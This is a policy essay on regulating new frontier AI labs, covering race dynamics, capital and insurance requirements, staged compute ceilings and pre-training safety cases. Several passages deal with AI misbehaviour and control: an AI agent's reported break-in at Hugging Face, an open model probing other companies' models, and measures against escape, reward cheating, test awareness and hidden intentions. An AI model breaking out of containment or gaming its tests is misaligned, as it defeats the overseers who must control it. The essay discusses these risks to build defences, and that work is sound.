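The absolute percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or skill on these scales. Several of the model's assumptions are also doubtful. AI developers release a series of models and learn from each other's mistakes, and there may never be a single moment when one of them wins. Safety work can make a product more useful to customers instead of only slowing its development. Every team in the model has the same values, so the model cannot describe a newcomer that cares more about safety than its competitors.

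### Two founders' reasons for joining the race

Anthropic disputes that last assumption. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that much safety research has to be done on the most capable models, so a lab that puts safety first needs to have such models itself. It also says that Anthropic finished the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid accelerating the AI race. Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and narrowed the gap between Claude and publicly available models.

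In the model, a careful team loses to a reckless one of equal skill. To reduce the risk, Anthropic would have to be ahead or change how the others behave. There is some evidence that it has changed their behavior. OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were also asking for frameworks by then, so Anthropic was not the only influence. Competitors seem to have influenced Anthropic too, since it gave their progress as the reason for withdrawing its pledge to pause.

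Musk's case for xAI started from a similar belief that he could not stop the race. In March 2023, the month he set up the company, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. That July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this was unrealistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He wanted a curious, truth-seeking AI, and SpaceX still describes Grok's purpose in those terms. He also argued that competitors were training their models to be politically correct instead of honest. A founder who thinks this badly of the other teams has high enmity, and in the model another entrant adds most to the danger when enmity is high.

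Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. This may reduce the rivalry between Anthropic and xAI, because a company that receives $15 billion a year from a competitor has less reason to mind that competitor's success. However, the money also pays for more chips on both sides.

Both founders reasoned that somebody would build the technology anyway, so it had better be them. The model shows why this can be sensible for each founder but bad for everyone. With enmity set at 0.5, a team scores 1 for its own safe win, 0.5 for a competitor's safe win and 0 for a disaster. An outsider watching a race between two teams has an expected score of 0.22. Joining as a third team of the same kind raises that score to 0.25, so the outsider joins, and the chance of disaster rises from 56 to 63 percent.

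This is a reason to make entry harder, because a founder does not bear all the harm that the extra pressure causes. But a rule that reduces the number of teams also affects which teams remain. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, while xAI was backed by the world's richest man. A capital requirement large enough to discourage most founders would have been more likely to stop Anthropic than xAI.

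## Research labs founded since 2024 and how they differ from new banks and airlines

Anthropic and xAI showed investors that a new company could reach the frontier, and dozens of others are now trying. The press calls them neolabs. They are research start-ups, often led by famous scientists, that look for a technical breakthrough before they look for customers. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent, or at most ten firms, had anything for sale. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that backs such labs, counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion raised over three years. The two counts cover different periods, and "neolab" has no fixed definition.

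Three of these labs show how much they vary. The figures for Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Reflection AI come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, a comparison by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Discovery Loop's figures are self-reported.

| | Founded | Reported funding | Staff | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Early 2024 | About $4.6 billion | About 230 | Beam, October 2026 |
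| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | About 50 | None |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | $1.2 billion | 43 | None |

### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean's company wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment and learning from the result. It is starting with machine learning and will be its own first customer. By December it said it had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents work on its models, its infrastructure and smaller research problems. The number means little on its own because a loop could involve anything from retraining a model to adjusting a single setting. Dean also wrote that his staff are at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae notes that the company gave no supporting data.

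Discovery Loop does not appear to have published a safety framework, a model report or an outside evaluation. That is unsurprising for a four-month-old firm, and Anthropic took more than two and a half years to write its framework. But Discovery Loop's agents were already working on its own models in its first months. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against profit but does not set a safety standard. Dean has said that the founders might make decisions against the company's financial interest, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*.

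FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to mainly use other companies' frontier models. If so, Discovery Loop may never do a training run large enough to meet a compute threshold, even if its agents become very good at improving AI systems.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" and says it will keep safety ahead of capability. Much of its $8 billion in funding comes from Nvidia, which invested in July 2026. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, and the commonly cited figure of $5 billion comes from Bloomberg, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold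 within 12 months.

Nvidia says it invested after getting unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research. The public has much less information. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 12 companies with published frontier safety policies. Neither SSI nor Reflection was among them. The list is a year old, and SSI may have published a policy since. SSI has released no model that a public report could describe. A company that plans to sell nothing before superintelligence could also go years without triggering any duty that begins at release.

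### Reflection AI

Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection to build coding agents. The company now specialises in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It announced its model Beam on 5 October 2026 and released the weights 11 days later (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam is well behind the frontier, scoring 30 on a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the fifth-best model scores 54.

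Beam probably also falls short of the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token, or fragment of text. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters at a time, and Reflection first trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection then used 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting graded. At a million billion operations a second per chip, this stage would add about 2.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to under a third of the threshold. The estimate is rough because these chips can run faster, but each would have had to sustain nearly four times the assumed speed for Beam to reach the threshold.

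Reflection has done more safety work in public than the other two. According to Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a safety job, the company has published an "Open Safety Framework" and a technical report on Beam's safety. The new employee would test models for several dangers, including loss of control and help with biological weapons, and use the results in decisions about release. The advertisement also mentions working with outside evaluators and government institutes before release, but no outside safety evaluation of Beam appears to be public.

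Such an evaluation would be useful because Beam has already done things its training did not target. When Reflection gave the model web access, it began to find and query other companies' language models, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Its browsing also improved during a phase of training that included no browsing tasks. Neither result is alarming, but both suggest that a developer cannot use the list of training tasks to predict everything a model will learn.

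### When three years would run out

A three-year monitoring period starting at founding would probably end before these labs have frontier models, which is when monitoring matters most. It would end in early 2027 for Reflection, in June 2027 for SSI and in August 2029 for Discovery Loop. FutureSearch's median forecasts for when they will first have a frontier model are October 2031, April 2031 and January 2038, respectively.

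These forecasts are very uncertain, and SSI's ranges from November 2027 to July 2039. FutureSearch also defines a frontier model as one of the world's top five, which is a harder standard to meet than passing 10^26 operations. But even the earliest date in SSI's range falls after its three years would be over. Airlines and banks do most of their learning after they open, so it is reasonable to start the period when they are founded or open. For a neolab, it would be better to start with its first training run above the threshold, or its first use of a model that powerful.

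### Experienced founders, inexperienced companies

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from Google DeepMind. They have seen how a large developer tests its models, which weakens the case for treating their firms as beginners. But their experience distinguishes neolabs from new banks and airlines less than it first seems to, because regulators require those firms to have experienced managers and still watch them closely.

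Hiring also dilutes a lab's experience. Reflection grew from roughly 60 people to 230 in about a year, so most of its staff have worked together only briefly. Some founders of other neolabs came straight from universities and have never worked in industry. A regulator would learn more by asking who can stop a training run, and whether that person has ever done it, than by reading the founders' biographies.

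### Money meant for spending

Unlike a new bank's capital, the money a lab raises is meant to be spent, usually well over half of it on computing power. Reflection pays about $150 million a month for one set of rented chips, according to FutureSearch. At that rate, its $4.6 billion would last about two and a half years if it had all the money in hand and no other costs.

New labs raise money in stages. Reflection announced $130 million in funding in March 2025, then raised $2 billion that October and about $2.5 billion more in March 2026. Staged funding is like staged permission in that investors can refuse to continue if they dislike what they see. However, investors mostly want progress towards a better model or a profitable business. A lab that needs another round within a year has a reason to produce an impressive demonstration quickly, and testing can delay it.

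On balance, this pattern strengthens the case for a financial requirement, because a lab may have little money left by the time its model is powerful enough to cause serious harm.

### Rented computing power

A lab can get computing power quickly by renting space in an existing data centre. Reflection's chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site came online in June 2026, four months before Reflection released Beam. New airlines and nuclear operators take much longer to get started. Airlines often lease their aircraft, but a new airline still needs time to hire crews and find routes. A nuclear operator spends years building a plant while its regulator monitors the work.

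Renting chips strengthens the case for limiting how fast a new lab can grow, and it makes those limits easier to enforce. The provider knows roughly how many chips a lab is using, so a regulator could require it to report large jobs or refuse to supply chips beyond an agreed limit. But the provider may also be a competitor. SpaceX, which rents chips to Reflection, owns xAI, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. Letting SpaceX decide whether Reflection had met a safety condition would create a conflict of interest. The regulator should make that decision and ask the provider only to carry it out.

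A lab that rents its chips also has fewer assets to cover victims' claims. A failed airline that owned its jets could sell them to pay those claims, but a lab that rents everything may have little besides its model weights and some unspent cash.

### Harm before the first customer

New banks and airlines cannot lose deposits or kill passengers until they start operating, so their regulators can wait until opening day for the final check. A nuclear reactor can harm people before it sells any electricity, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a hold point before fuel loading.

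AI labs are more like nuclear reactors than banks or airlines in that they can cause harm before they launch a product, as the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face showed. Discovery Loop is using its agents on its own systems first, and SSI may have no customers for years, so a check at product launch would come too late for both.

This is a strong argument for checking every lab before training or internal use, but a weaker one for imposing an extra duty on new labs, since OpenAI is an established developer.

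### Weights that nobody can recall

No agency could withdraw Reflection's model Beam the way the FAA could ground ValuJet within weeks of its crash, because anyone may already have downloaded the weights. Reflection also launched Beam with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Reflection's job advertisement lists resistance to such retraining among the research problems its safety staff should work on. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw after release can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it.

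Britain caps a new bank's deposits, but there is no equivalent way to limit a model's use once its weights are public. This strengthens the case for a thorough check before a new lab's first open release. The closest substitute for a cap is to let a limited group use the model through the developer's own servers before the release. Reflection offered selected users early access, but it released Beam only 11 days after announcing it.

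Two facts limit the argument. Irreversibility is not specific to new firms, since Meta, an established firm, released a larger open-weight model the day before Beam's release. Beam also scored 30 on the index, while the best open-weight model scored 46, so Beam probably gives malicious users little they could not already get. The check should therefore depend on what a model can do. American policy has so far done the opposite. In August 2026 the White House finalised an exemption for American open-weight models from security reviews before release, according to FutureSearch.

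### No insurance fund and no inspection record

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FDIC's fund or the nuclear industry's shared insurance pool, so people harmed by a new lab's model could recover only what the lab and any private insurer could pay. This strengthens the case for requiring insurance or capital. An insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect the lab, much as the FDIC inspects banks.

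Extra duties for new banks make sense partly because examiners have decades of reports on established banks and know what a sound one looks like. Nobody has inspected established AI developers in the same way for nearly as long. A regulator would have to examine every frontier developer before it could say where new ones need closer examination. For now, that weakens the case for a rule that applies only to new developers.

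### Moving abroad

A lab can move more easily than a bank, which needs a licence wherever it takes deposits, or a reactor, which stays where it was built, because a lab consists mainly of people, files and a rental contract. SSI has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026). Reflection is recruiting safety staff for London and three American cities. Founders can also find money outside the United States. According to Radical Ventures, companies in Canada, Britain and continental Europe received nearly half of the recent billion-dollar funding rounds for Western model developers outside the largest labs.

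Labs can move abroad, which weakens the case for a heavy requirement that only one country imposes. But many have reasons to stay. Reflection has agreements with the Energy Department and the Pentagon, which it would risk by leaving. It also warns job applicants that some positions may require government authorisation under export controls. A short delay or a modest insurance premium would be unlikely to drive away a lab with such ties, but a requirement to set aside a billion dollars might lead the next founders to start in another country.

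### What happens when a lab is sold

The neolabs in The Economist's count are too young to have a five-year survival rate, so no one knows yet how many will survive. New banks, for comparison, almost never fail in their first two years. Survival figures for start-ups in general would be a poor substitute, because these labs have raised an average of nearly $800 million each. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs not to reach the frontier and describes two main alternatives, a sale of the team or a wind-down, but it does not say how often either happens.

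Survival is also hard to define, as Inflection AI shows. Inflection raised about $1.5 billion and built its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection kept its weights, its chatbot and its users' conversations, and continued with a new chief executive and a much smaller team. It would count as a survivor in a table of survival rates, but the concern for a safety regulator is that the people who understood the models had moved to Microsoft while the original weights stayed at Inflection. Britain's competition authority cleared the deal in September 2024, but its job was to judge the effect on competition, not whether the remaining staff could keep the weights secure.

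Deals of this kind, which investors call reverse acquihires, still happen. Newcomer's *VC Funding Keeps Flowing* names the neolab Decart as a recent target of Amazon. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in early talks to buy Reflection or increase its stake. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, notes that hiring Reflection's staff and taking its technology, rather than buying the company, could avoid a lengthy review. In November Nvidia was also in advanced talks to buy Inception, a lab founded in 2024, for at least $500 million. Inception's three founders were expected to join Nvidia, but it was unclear whether its Mercury models would continue as a separate product, according to ITHome's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾 5 亿美元，收购“比 ChatGPT 更快的 AI”公司 Inception*.

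A sale can improve safety if the buyer has better security and more experienced testers. DeYoung's bank research also suggests that blocking sales can leave weak firms to fail. But if a monitoring period applied only to the original company, the regulator would lose track of a team that moved. A rule could instead require the seller to tell the regulator who will hold each copy of the weights and who will be responsible for known problems with the model.

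### What happens when a lab closes

Neolabs could soon find it harder to raise money. Radical Ventures ranks Nvidia as the most active investor in them, and start-ups expect Nvidia to invest less after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. One analyst estimated that this could remove $50 billion or more from the market, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*. That figure covers Nvidia's support for data centres and other companies as well as neolabs.

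When an American bank fails, the FDIC takes control, usually moves the deposits to another bank within days, and sells the loans. A change of owner doesn't make the loans more dangerous to the public, but it might make a powerful model's weights more dangerous if the buyer had poor security or wanted to misuse them. The weights could be one of the few valuable things a failed lab owned, and a bankruptcy court's main concern would be getting a good price for the creditors.

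When a company goes bankrupt, its sensitive data can be sold. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and sold its business, including genetic data from millions of customers, for $305 million to a non-profit led by its co-founder. The court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the sale, as American law provides for some bankruptcy sales of personal data. No similar step exists for model weights, although export controls or a review of foreign investment might stop some foreign buyers.

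Staff may leave well before a court is involved. Radical Ventures warns that employees of a failing lab may go to established companies that offer ten times the pay. The lab could still hold a dangerous model after the people who guarded it had left. If an open-weight lab such as Reflection closed, copies of its model, Beam, would keep running on other people's machines, with nobody responsible for fixing them.

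## Capital, compute and safety-case rules applied to one new lab

No government appears to have imposed a capital requirement, a compute ceiling or a compulsory safety case on a new AI developer, so this section applies these rules to a hypothetical lab. The lab has raised $1.2 billion, has no revenue and plans a training run of 10^26 operations. All figures below are illustrative. The chip price is assumed, and nobody has measured the chance that a training run causes a disaster.

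| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Money raised | $1.2 billion |
| Spending | $50 million a month, including $36.5 million for chips |
| Chips rented | 25,000, at $2 an hour each |
| Useful speed of one chip | 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
| Possible harm to outsiders | $10 billion |
| Chance that the run causes it | 0.10 percent, or 0.05 percent if the lab spends $3 million on a precaution |

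The precaution might be a second barrier between the model and the internet.

### Capital: what the lab has to lose

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) why a firm that cannot pay for a disaster does too little to prevent one. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but a court could take only the company's $100 million. The company therefore has no more financial reason to avoid that accident than to avoid one that does $100 million of damage.

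In the model, a firm spends *x* on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* is the harm and *y* is what the firm owns. The firm considers only what it would have to pay itself:

*cost to society = x + p(x) × h*

*cost to the firm = x + p(x) × (the smaller of y and h)*

If *y* is less than *h*, the firm spends too little on care, and a poorer firm spends less than a richer one. The table applies this to the lab's $3 million precaution.

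| Who decides | Amount at stake | Expected saving | Net gain after paying $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 billion | $5 million | $2 million |
| The lab, with all its money unspent | $1.2 billion | $0.6 million | −$2.4 million |
| The lab after 18 months | $300 million | $0.15 million | −$2.85 million |
| A lab with $6 billion | $6 billion | $3 million | 0 |

The lab's financial incentive to take precautions shrinks as it spends its money, just as its models are becoming more powerful. Its founders may well pay the $3 million anyway, because they do not want to cause a disaster. The gap matters more for expensive precautions, such as a three-month delay that would cost the lab $150 million. Society would break even if the delay cut the chance of the harm by 1.5 percentage points, but the lab would save only $18 million in expected liability.

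The $6 billion figure assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. American courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing. Under that rule, taking the precaution would remove the lab's entire expected liability, so a lab with $3 billion would take it. This holds only if a court would count the precaution as part of reasonable care, which is uncertain in a field with few settled practices. The lab would also need more money at stake if victims might never trace the harm to it. If the chance of their doing so were even, no amount would be enough under strict liability, because even a lab that could pay the full $10 billion would expect the precaution to save it only $2.5 million.

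Safety rules could weaken these incentives if a company that followed them could no longer be sued. Dario Amodei has proposed federal rules that would leave companies liable even when they comply, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### A minimum level of assets

One remedy is to bar firms whose assets fall below a set amount. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) shows that such a minimum excludes the firms that would take the least care, but also some firms whose work is worth more than its expected harm. The best minimum is therefore lower than the full harm. A firm with $9.9 billion would be almost as careful as one with the full $10 billion, so excluding it would prevent very little damage and lose whatever good it might do.

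In Shavell's basic model, a minimum is worth having only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when firms take no care. If the chance of disaster without care is 0.10 percent, that expected harm is $10 million. Investors who put $1.2 billion into a lab presumably hope to gain far more than $10 million, so under the model no minimum would be justified. If the average gain were $500 million, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 5 percent for a minimum to be worth having.

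The basic model treats a firm's assets as fixed, but AI labs can raise more money. Shavell expects this ability to justify a higher minimum asset requirement, because fewer worthwhile firms would be shut out. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) model care as reducing the size of the harm instead of its probability, and find that a complete ban on firms that cannot pay may be best.

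That change matters for this lab. Suppose it could spend $3 million on an emergency shutdown system that would reduce a $10 billion harm to $5 billion. At a 0.10 percent chance of disaster, the system would again cut society's expected loss by $5 million. It would not cut the lab's own expected loss, because either disaster would bankrupt it. The lab would gain from buying the system only if it had more than $8 billion at stake.

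A $6 billion minimum would exclude Discovery Loop and Reflection AI, which has raised about $4.6 billion. Safe Superintelligence would qualify only until it had spent about $2 billion of its funding. Even for a lab that could raise the reserve, holding it in safe bonds that pay 4 percent would cost $660 million a year if investors want a 15 percent return. If the aim is to induce the lab to take a $3 million precaution, that is far more than the precaution itself costs. A regulator that knew about the precaution could require it directly.

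Shavell's 2005 model excludes that option because it assumes officials cannot observe how careful a firm is. Capital requirements are most useful for precautions that regulators don't know about or cannot check. An unfamiliar technology may involve many of these, but a regulator should still start with the precautions it can name.

### A smaller reserve

A reserve of six months' expenses, like the buffer for new British banks, would be $300 million, leaving the lab $900 million to spend, enough for 18 months. The reserve alone would give the lab only a $150,000 incentive to take the precaution, so it would hardly change how the lab trains its model.

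The reserve could, however, pay for an orderly closure. Suppose a wind-down plan kept 30 security and engineering staff for a year, at $1 million each, to guard the weights and destroy or transfer them safely. That would cost $30 million, a tenth of the reserve. If the reserve is mainly meant to fund closure, $300 million is probably too much.

The reserve would have to be in cash or government bonds, because rented chips belong to somebody else and the lab's own chips lose value quickly. It should also be held in an account that lenders cannot claim, because a company can borrow against its assets and leave little for anyone else. Shavell notes that firms can shield assets from liability. A lab could do so by putting its weights in one company and its risky experiments in another, so a regulator would need to treat the two as one company.

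A reserve would be a poor way to compensate victims. Shavell cites a 2002 survey in which victims received 42 percent of what defendants paid in American injury cases, with much of the rest going to lawyers. At that rate, victims would receive about $126 million of $300 million in payments, just over 1 percent of the assumed harm.

### Insurance instead of capital

Insurance could cover a large harm without locking up billions of dollars. The lab has $1.2 billion, so it would need another $8.8 billion of cover. An insurer that charged only the expected loss would charge $8.8 million without the precaution and $4.4 million with it. The precaution would save the lab $4.4 million in premiums and $0.6 million in its own expected losses. The total equals the $5 million that society saves, so the lab would take the precaution.

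This works only if the insurer can check that the lab took the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, and the lab again saves only $0.6 million by taking it. The lab would save nothing if the policy also covered the first $1.2 billion of losses. Shavell concludes that when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance can be worse than a minimum level of assets. In his 1986 article he says insurers can check for a safety device more easily than they can judge how well a company trains its operators. At an AI lab, an insurer could probably confirm that a second network barrier exists, but would struggle to tell whether managers take warnings seriously.

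The lab would not voluntarily insure the whole $10 billion, because 88 percent of the premium would go toward losses that it could not have paid itself.

Insurers would probably not sell such a policy to a new lab. Its $8.8 billion of cover is more than 17 times the $500 million of private insurance that each American owner of a large reactor buys. A 0.05 percent chance means one disaster in 2,000 runs, and no insurer has data on anything like that many frontier training runs. If the true chance were ten times higher, the fair premium would be $44 million instead of $4.4 million. Compulsory cover of a few hundred million dollars is more realistic. It would do little for victims of a $10 billion disaster, but it would give an outside company a financial reason to inspect the lab.

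Liability could also extend to the lab's large investors or its parent company. Shavell finds that extending liability works best when the additional party can see how careful the firm is. Nvidia, for example, examined Safe Superintelligence's private research before investing. But such a rule might deter the backers best able to bear the risk.

Some harms are too large for any of these arrangements to cover. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, more than any company or insurer could pay. Money also cannot make up for a permanent loss of control over AI. Harms on that scale have to be prevented, so testing the model and limiting its training matter more than capital.

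### Compute: why price is a weak barrier

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that no start-up could raise the investment that future frontier runs would need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected runs of around 2 × 10^29 operations to be possible by 2030, with data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But legal thresholds in the United States stand at 10^26, and the lab can easily afford that:

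*10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds*

*= about 69 million chip-hours, or $139 million at $2 an hour*

That is less than 12 percent of the lab's money, and less than Reflection pays in a month for one set of chips. Even at $4 per chip-hour, the run would cost $278 million. With 25,000 chips, it would take about 116 days. The assumed speed allows for the time a chip spends waiting for data. Salaries, experiments and failed runs add to the bill, but price alone will not keep a well-funded newcomer below the threshold.

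### A minimum for safety work

A compute rule could set a minimum, a ceiling or both. A minimum would reserve some of the lab's computing power for safety work, such as testing for dangerous abilities. Ten percent of the planned run would be 10^25 operations, or about $14 million. The lab could afford that, and the reserve would prevent it from finishing a model with no chips left for testing.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less likely to do harm and a better product, so a lab could meet a 10 percent minimum by relabelling work it had already planned. Anthropic faces a similar question because, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it exempts safety work from its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on future models. A regulator would do better to require particular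 tests and let the lab work out how many chips those tests need.

### A ceiling raised in stages

A ceiling would limit the size of the lab's training runs until it had shown it could manage smaller ones. British regulators do something similar when they cap a new bank's deposits. The table gives one possible schedule.

| Stage | Ceiling (operations) | Chip cost | Time on 25,000 chips | What the lab must show before moving on |
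|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 | $14 million | 12 days | Outside testers cannot steal the weights, and staff can halt a run |
| 2 | 3 × 10^25 | $42 million | 35 days | The model's abilities fall within the range the lab predicted |
| 3 | 10^26 | $139 million | 116 days | A full safety case for internal use, then another for release |

The first two runs would cost $56 million, though the lab would probably train some smaller models anyway. Delay could cost more, since two 30-day reviews would cost $100 million if the lab's chips sat idle, although in practice it could use them for other experiments. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model "very substantial", because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The regulator would therefore need firm deadlines for its reviews.

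The stages are useful mainly for the evidence they produce. If a lab correctly predicts what its second model can do, the regulator has some reason to trust its predictions about the third. Limiting each step to about a threefold increase also makes prediction easier than it would be with a tenfold jump.

A ceiling on training compute limits harm less reliably than a cap on a bank's deposits, because a model trained with 10^25 operations has no fixed limit on the damage it can do. The lab could also use all 25,000 chips to run thousands of copies of a smaller model as agents. A sensible ceiling would cover the number of chips used to run models as well as the number used to train them.

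### Enforcement through chip providers

Companies that rent out chips could report large jobs and enforce the compute ceiling. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips conditional on following the rules, and having the largest data centres submit anonymised usage reports. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, but it would reveal nothing else about the work. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order on AI, since revoked, called for reports on large training runs and data centres.

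The lab could get around a simple version of this rule by splitting its run among five providers. Each would see 5,000 chips and only 2 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator would have to add up the reports. Splitting a run between distant sites makes training harder, but Belfield acknowledges that better methods for doing this would weaken his approach. Chip-hours also don't show whether a lab is training a model or serving customers. If the lab owned its data centre, no provider would report it, so the regulator would need to inspect the site.

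### What a compute count leaves out

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, cost about $35 million and fit under the stage-two ceiling. The regulator would have to lower the ceilings regularly, which would annoy labs that had planned around them.

A lab can also start from another developer's model. It might download weights trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and add 2 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model would have taken 10^26 operations to train, but the lab would have paid for only a fifth of them. A rule could count both parts, provided the original developer published its figure.

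Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to count. The lab's model gains some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A lab that rents access to a competitor's best model and uses it as an agent may not train anything.

Limits based on a model's abilities would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds, under which each company would prove that it has adequate safeguards before its model passes the next threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot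 verify the figures OpenAI has published.

Compute is easier to check before training, while ability tests are a better guide afterwards. A regulator could use compute to decide when to examine a lab, and test results to decide what the lab may do next.

### What a safety case can cover before training

Most work on AI safety cases concerns systems that already exist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also covers development, including training, but focuses on internal deployment, when a company's own staff start to use the model.

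Belfield proposes that developers submit a structured safety case before starting a frontier training run. The case would describe the model's expected abilities and risks, the lab's information security and its testing plans. Regulators might eventually have to approve it, as they already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The table separates the parts of the case that the lab could support before training from those it could not.

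| Claim | Evidence available before training | Evidence that must wait |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves cannot take the weights | Hired intruders try to steal a smaller model | Attacks on the final system, including by insiders |
| The model cannot escape its test environment | Existing models try to break out | The new model tries, at intervals during training |
| Staff will halt a dangerous run | Written authority to stop it, and an unannounced drill | How staff respond to real warnings |
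| The model will lack certain dangerous abilities | Trends from smaller models | Tests of the model itself |
| The model will behave as intended | Very little | Tests, monitoring and limited use |

The first three rows depend mostly on the lab, so a regulator can require good evidence before training starts. Belfield notes that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level is the first at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or its own employees from stealing its model weights.

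The fourth row depends on a forecast, which could be wrong. For example, Reflection's Beam improved at browsing during training that included no browsing tasks. The lab's case should therefore include rules for stopping, such as a promise to pause if the model scores above the predicted range on a test of hacking skill a third of the way through the run. The fifth row has to stay almost empty until there is a model to test, so a regulator that demanded a complete safety case before training would either block every run or accept guesses.

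### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This check would come partway through training, when the model already exists. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

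The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which fall under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should:

- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test;
- track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training stops;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions;
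- use partly trained versions of the model to search for holes in the test environment;
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- watch agents live, with a system that can pause a run and alert a member of staff.

The list would suit a new lab fairly well because most of it concerns procedures that a small team can copy. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so the lab could complete its initial training without following them. How much that matters depends on the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, which in Beam's case was nearly nine-tenths by the rough estimate above. The guidelines also do not cover internal or public use of the model.

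OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour. It trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. The two reviews resemble hold points in nuclear licensing, except that OpenAI's own committees decide whether to proceed.

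### What evidence a new lab lacks

The lab can copy OpenAI's procedures, but it has no strong models of its own to test its containment. It could rent one from an established developer, if that developer lets customers use its model to attack a test environment. The lab also has no past predictions to compare with results, and no records of how its staff responded to real incidents.

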